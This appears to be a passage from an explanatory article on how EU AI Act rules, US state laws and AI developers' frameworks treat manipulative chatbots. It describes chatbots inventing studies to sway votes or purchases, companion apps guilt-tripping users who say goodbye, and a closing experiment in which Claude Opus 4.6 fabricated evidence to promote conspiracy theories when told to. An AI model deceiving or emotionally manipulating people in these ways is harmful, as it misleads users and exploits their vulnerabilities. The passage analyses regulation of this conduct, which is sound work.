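The table applies the four conditions to two tactics. In the first, a campaign's chatbot invents a study about immigration to win over a voter. In the second, a companion app answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?"

| Condition | Invented study | Guilt-inducing farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses the system in the EU | Yes | Yes |
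| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, if the chatbot invents evidence in order to persuade | Probably, since the reply exploits guilt |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Possibly, if the study changes the person's vote | Unlikely from one reply |
| Significant harm | Doubtful | Unlikely from one reply, possible if the user becomes dependent |

Harm is the requirement of the ban that the political case is most likely to fail. Someone who votes differently because of an invented study has been wronged, but has not obviously suffered physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. The Commission mentions broader harm to society mainly as something that can compound these harms. A regulator could still argue that deceiving many voters is significant harm, but the argument is untested. Inventing a study to claim that a vaccine kills people would be easier to bring under the ban,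 because someone who believed the claim could refuse the vaccine and die.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a reply like this one kept people in the conversation for less than half a minute longer, so a single reply has too small an effect. A year of such replies to someone already attached could be different, and the Commission lists cumulative effects among the things to consider.

Two of its examples show where the line falls for companion apps. An app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could meet the conditions. An app that seems human and keeps people engaged does not meet them if it neither creates unhealthy dependence nor uses other manipulative practices. A regulator would therefore need evidence about what happens to an app's users over time, which an audit of its farewell messages cannot provide.

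Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act also protects children by banning systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), though exploiting it can still violate Article 5(1)(a).

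Consumer law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out, because it has no threshold of significant harm. If a supplement shop's chatbot cites the Copenhagen trial and Mira spends €15 on tablets, her loss is too small for the AI Act to apply. But the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading practices that are likely to change what an average consumer buys. A seller can break that rule by presenting accurate information misleadingly, so the directive could also cover selective use of true facts. It doesn't protect the voter, because it applies only to commercial practices.

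### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

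The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling users that they are talking to an AI. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One clear notice will usually be enough, but companion apps and chatbots that give health or financial advice will probably need to repeat it. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it.

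The guidelines list social network bots among the systems covered, so the rule seems to apply to accounts like those the Zurich team ran on Reddit. However, two exceptions might apply. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though ethics rules on consent still apply. The guidelines also exclude replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation, and the Zurich team claimed to have read every comment before posting it. A person who uses AI to write about an invented bereavement might therefore not have to disclose anything under this rule.

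Telling people that they are talking to an AI also gives them only limited protection. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires this kind of label, which made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The article does not require disclosure of the chatbot's instructions to persuade, although showing people those instructions roughly halved the persuasive effect.

The guidelines go slightly further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. Agents should disclose whom they act for as well as what they are. If this rule also covered sales and campaign chatbots, Mira would learn that the supplement shop is behind the advice, but not that the trial is fake.

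The European Commission notes that a system can comply with the disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act and still break the ban on manipulation in Article 5.

### State laws in the United States

American states have also relied mainly on disclosure. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. It would cover a campaign bot that poses as a neighbour and lies about a candidate. It would not cover most of the Zurich comments, which argued about opinions without selling anything or seeking votes. The law also does not apply to a bot that discloses that it is a bot, even if it cites invented studies.

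Newer laws cover companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. Operators must also send users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours that suggests taking a break.

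Neither reminder would do much to counter a manipulative goodbye, which worked on Jessie's users even though they knew she was an AI. An earlier draft of SB 243 came closer to regulating the tactics themselves. It would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

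Both states also require operators to have procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm. California's must include measures to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, a requirement that might cover the companion that threatened to kill itself if its user left. Washington State's HB 2225, from 2026, more directly targets companions that feign distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation.

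### Developers' own rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published rules that bear on manipulation, but the rules do different jobs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now reserves the framework for abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It instead handles persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and setting rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec.

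The experiments partly support this decision. No study of a single conversation has shown harm on that scale, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the models' effect on political opinion had faded. But the decision leaves the framework without a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model. Usage restrictions work only if the company notices a customer breaking them, and someone running a downloaded model never agreed to them.

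Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. The threshold is based on outcomes and bans no particular tactic, so a chatbot could invent studies every day without reaching it.

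In the company's 2026 evaluations, Akbulut and colleagues also measured process, counting manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour. Measuring both is useful because a reply can be manipulative without changing what the user believes or does. But the cues leave out invented evidence, and it is unclear how many changed minds in an experiment would indicate severe harm outside it. The threshold therefore still depends heavily on the company's judgement.

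Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has the most direct rules on how an AI may persuade. It forbids nearly all lying and deception, including white lies. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

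Under these rules, Claude could not have told Jonas about the invented trial, however much it helped him. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a persona or restrict its subjects, but under the constitution they may not turn it against their users through false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation. A companion built on Claude should therefore not make people feel guilty for leaving.

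The honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. If Mira asks for a one-sided essay in favour of magnesium, writing it is not a lie, because she and Claude both know it is one-sided. Requests to help deceive a third person, such as a campaign's request for misleading leaflets, are a separate matter. Under the constitution, Claude weighs the harms and benefits of helping.

Developers also have to train their models to follow rules about conduct. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it nearly always complied and made many false claims. The participants had not asked for a one-sided case, so the allowance for persuasive essays does not obviously excuse this. GPT-5.2 usually argued for the truth instead, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.
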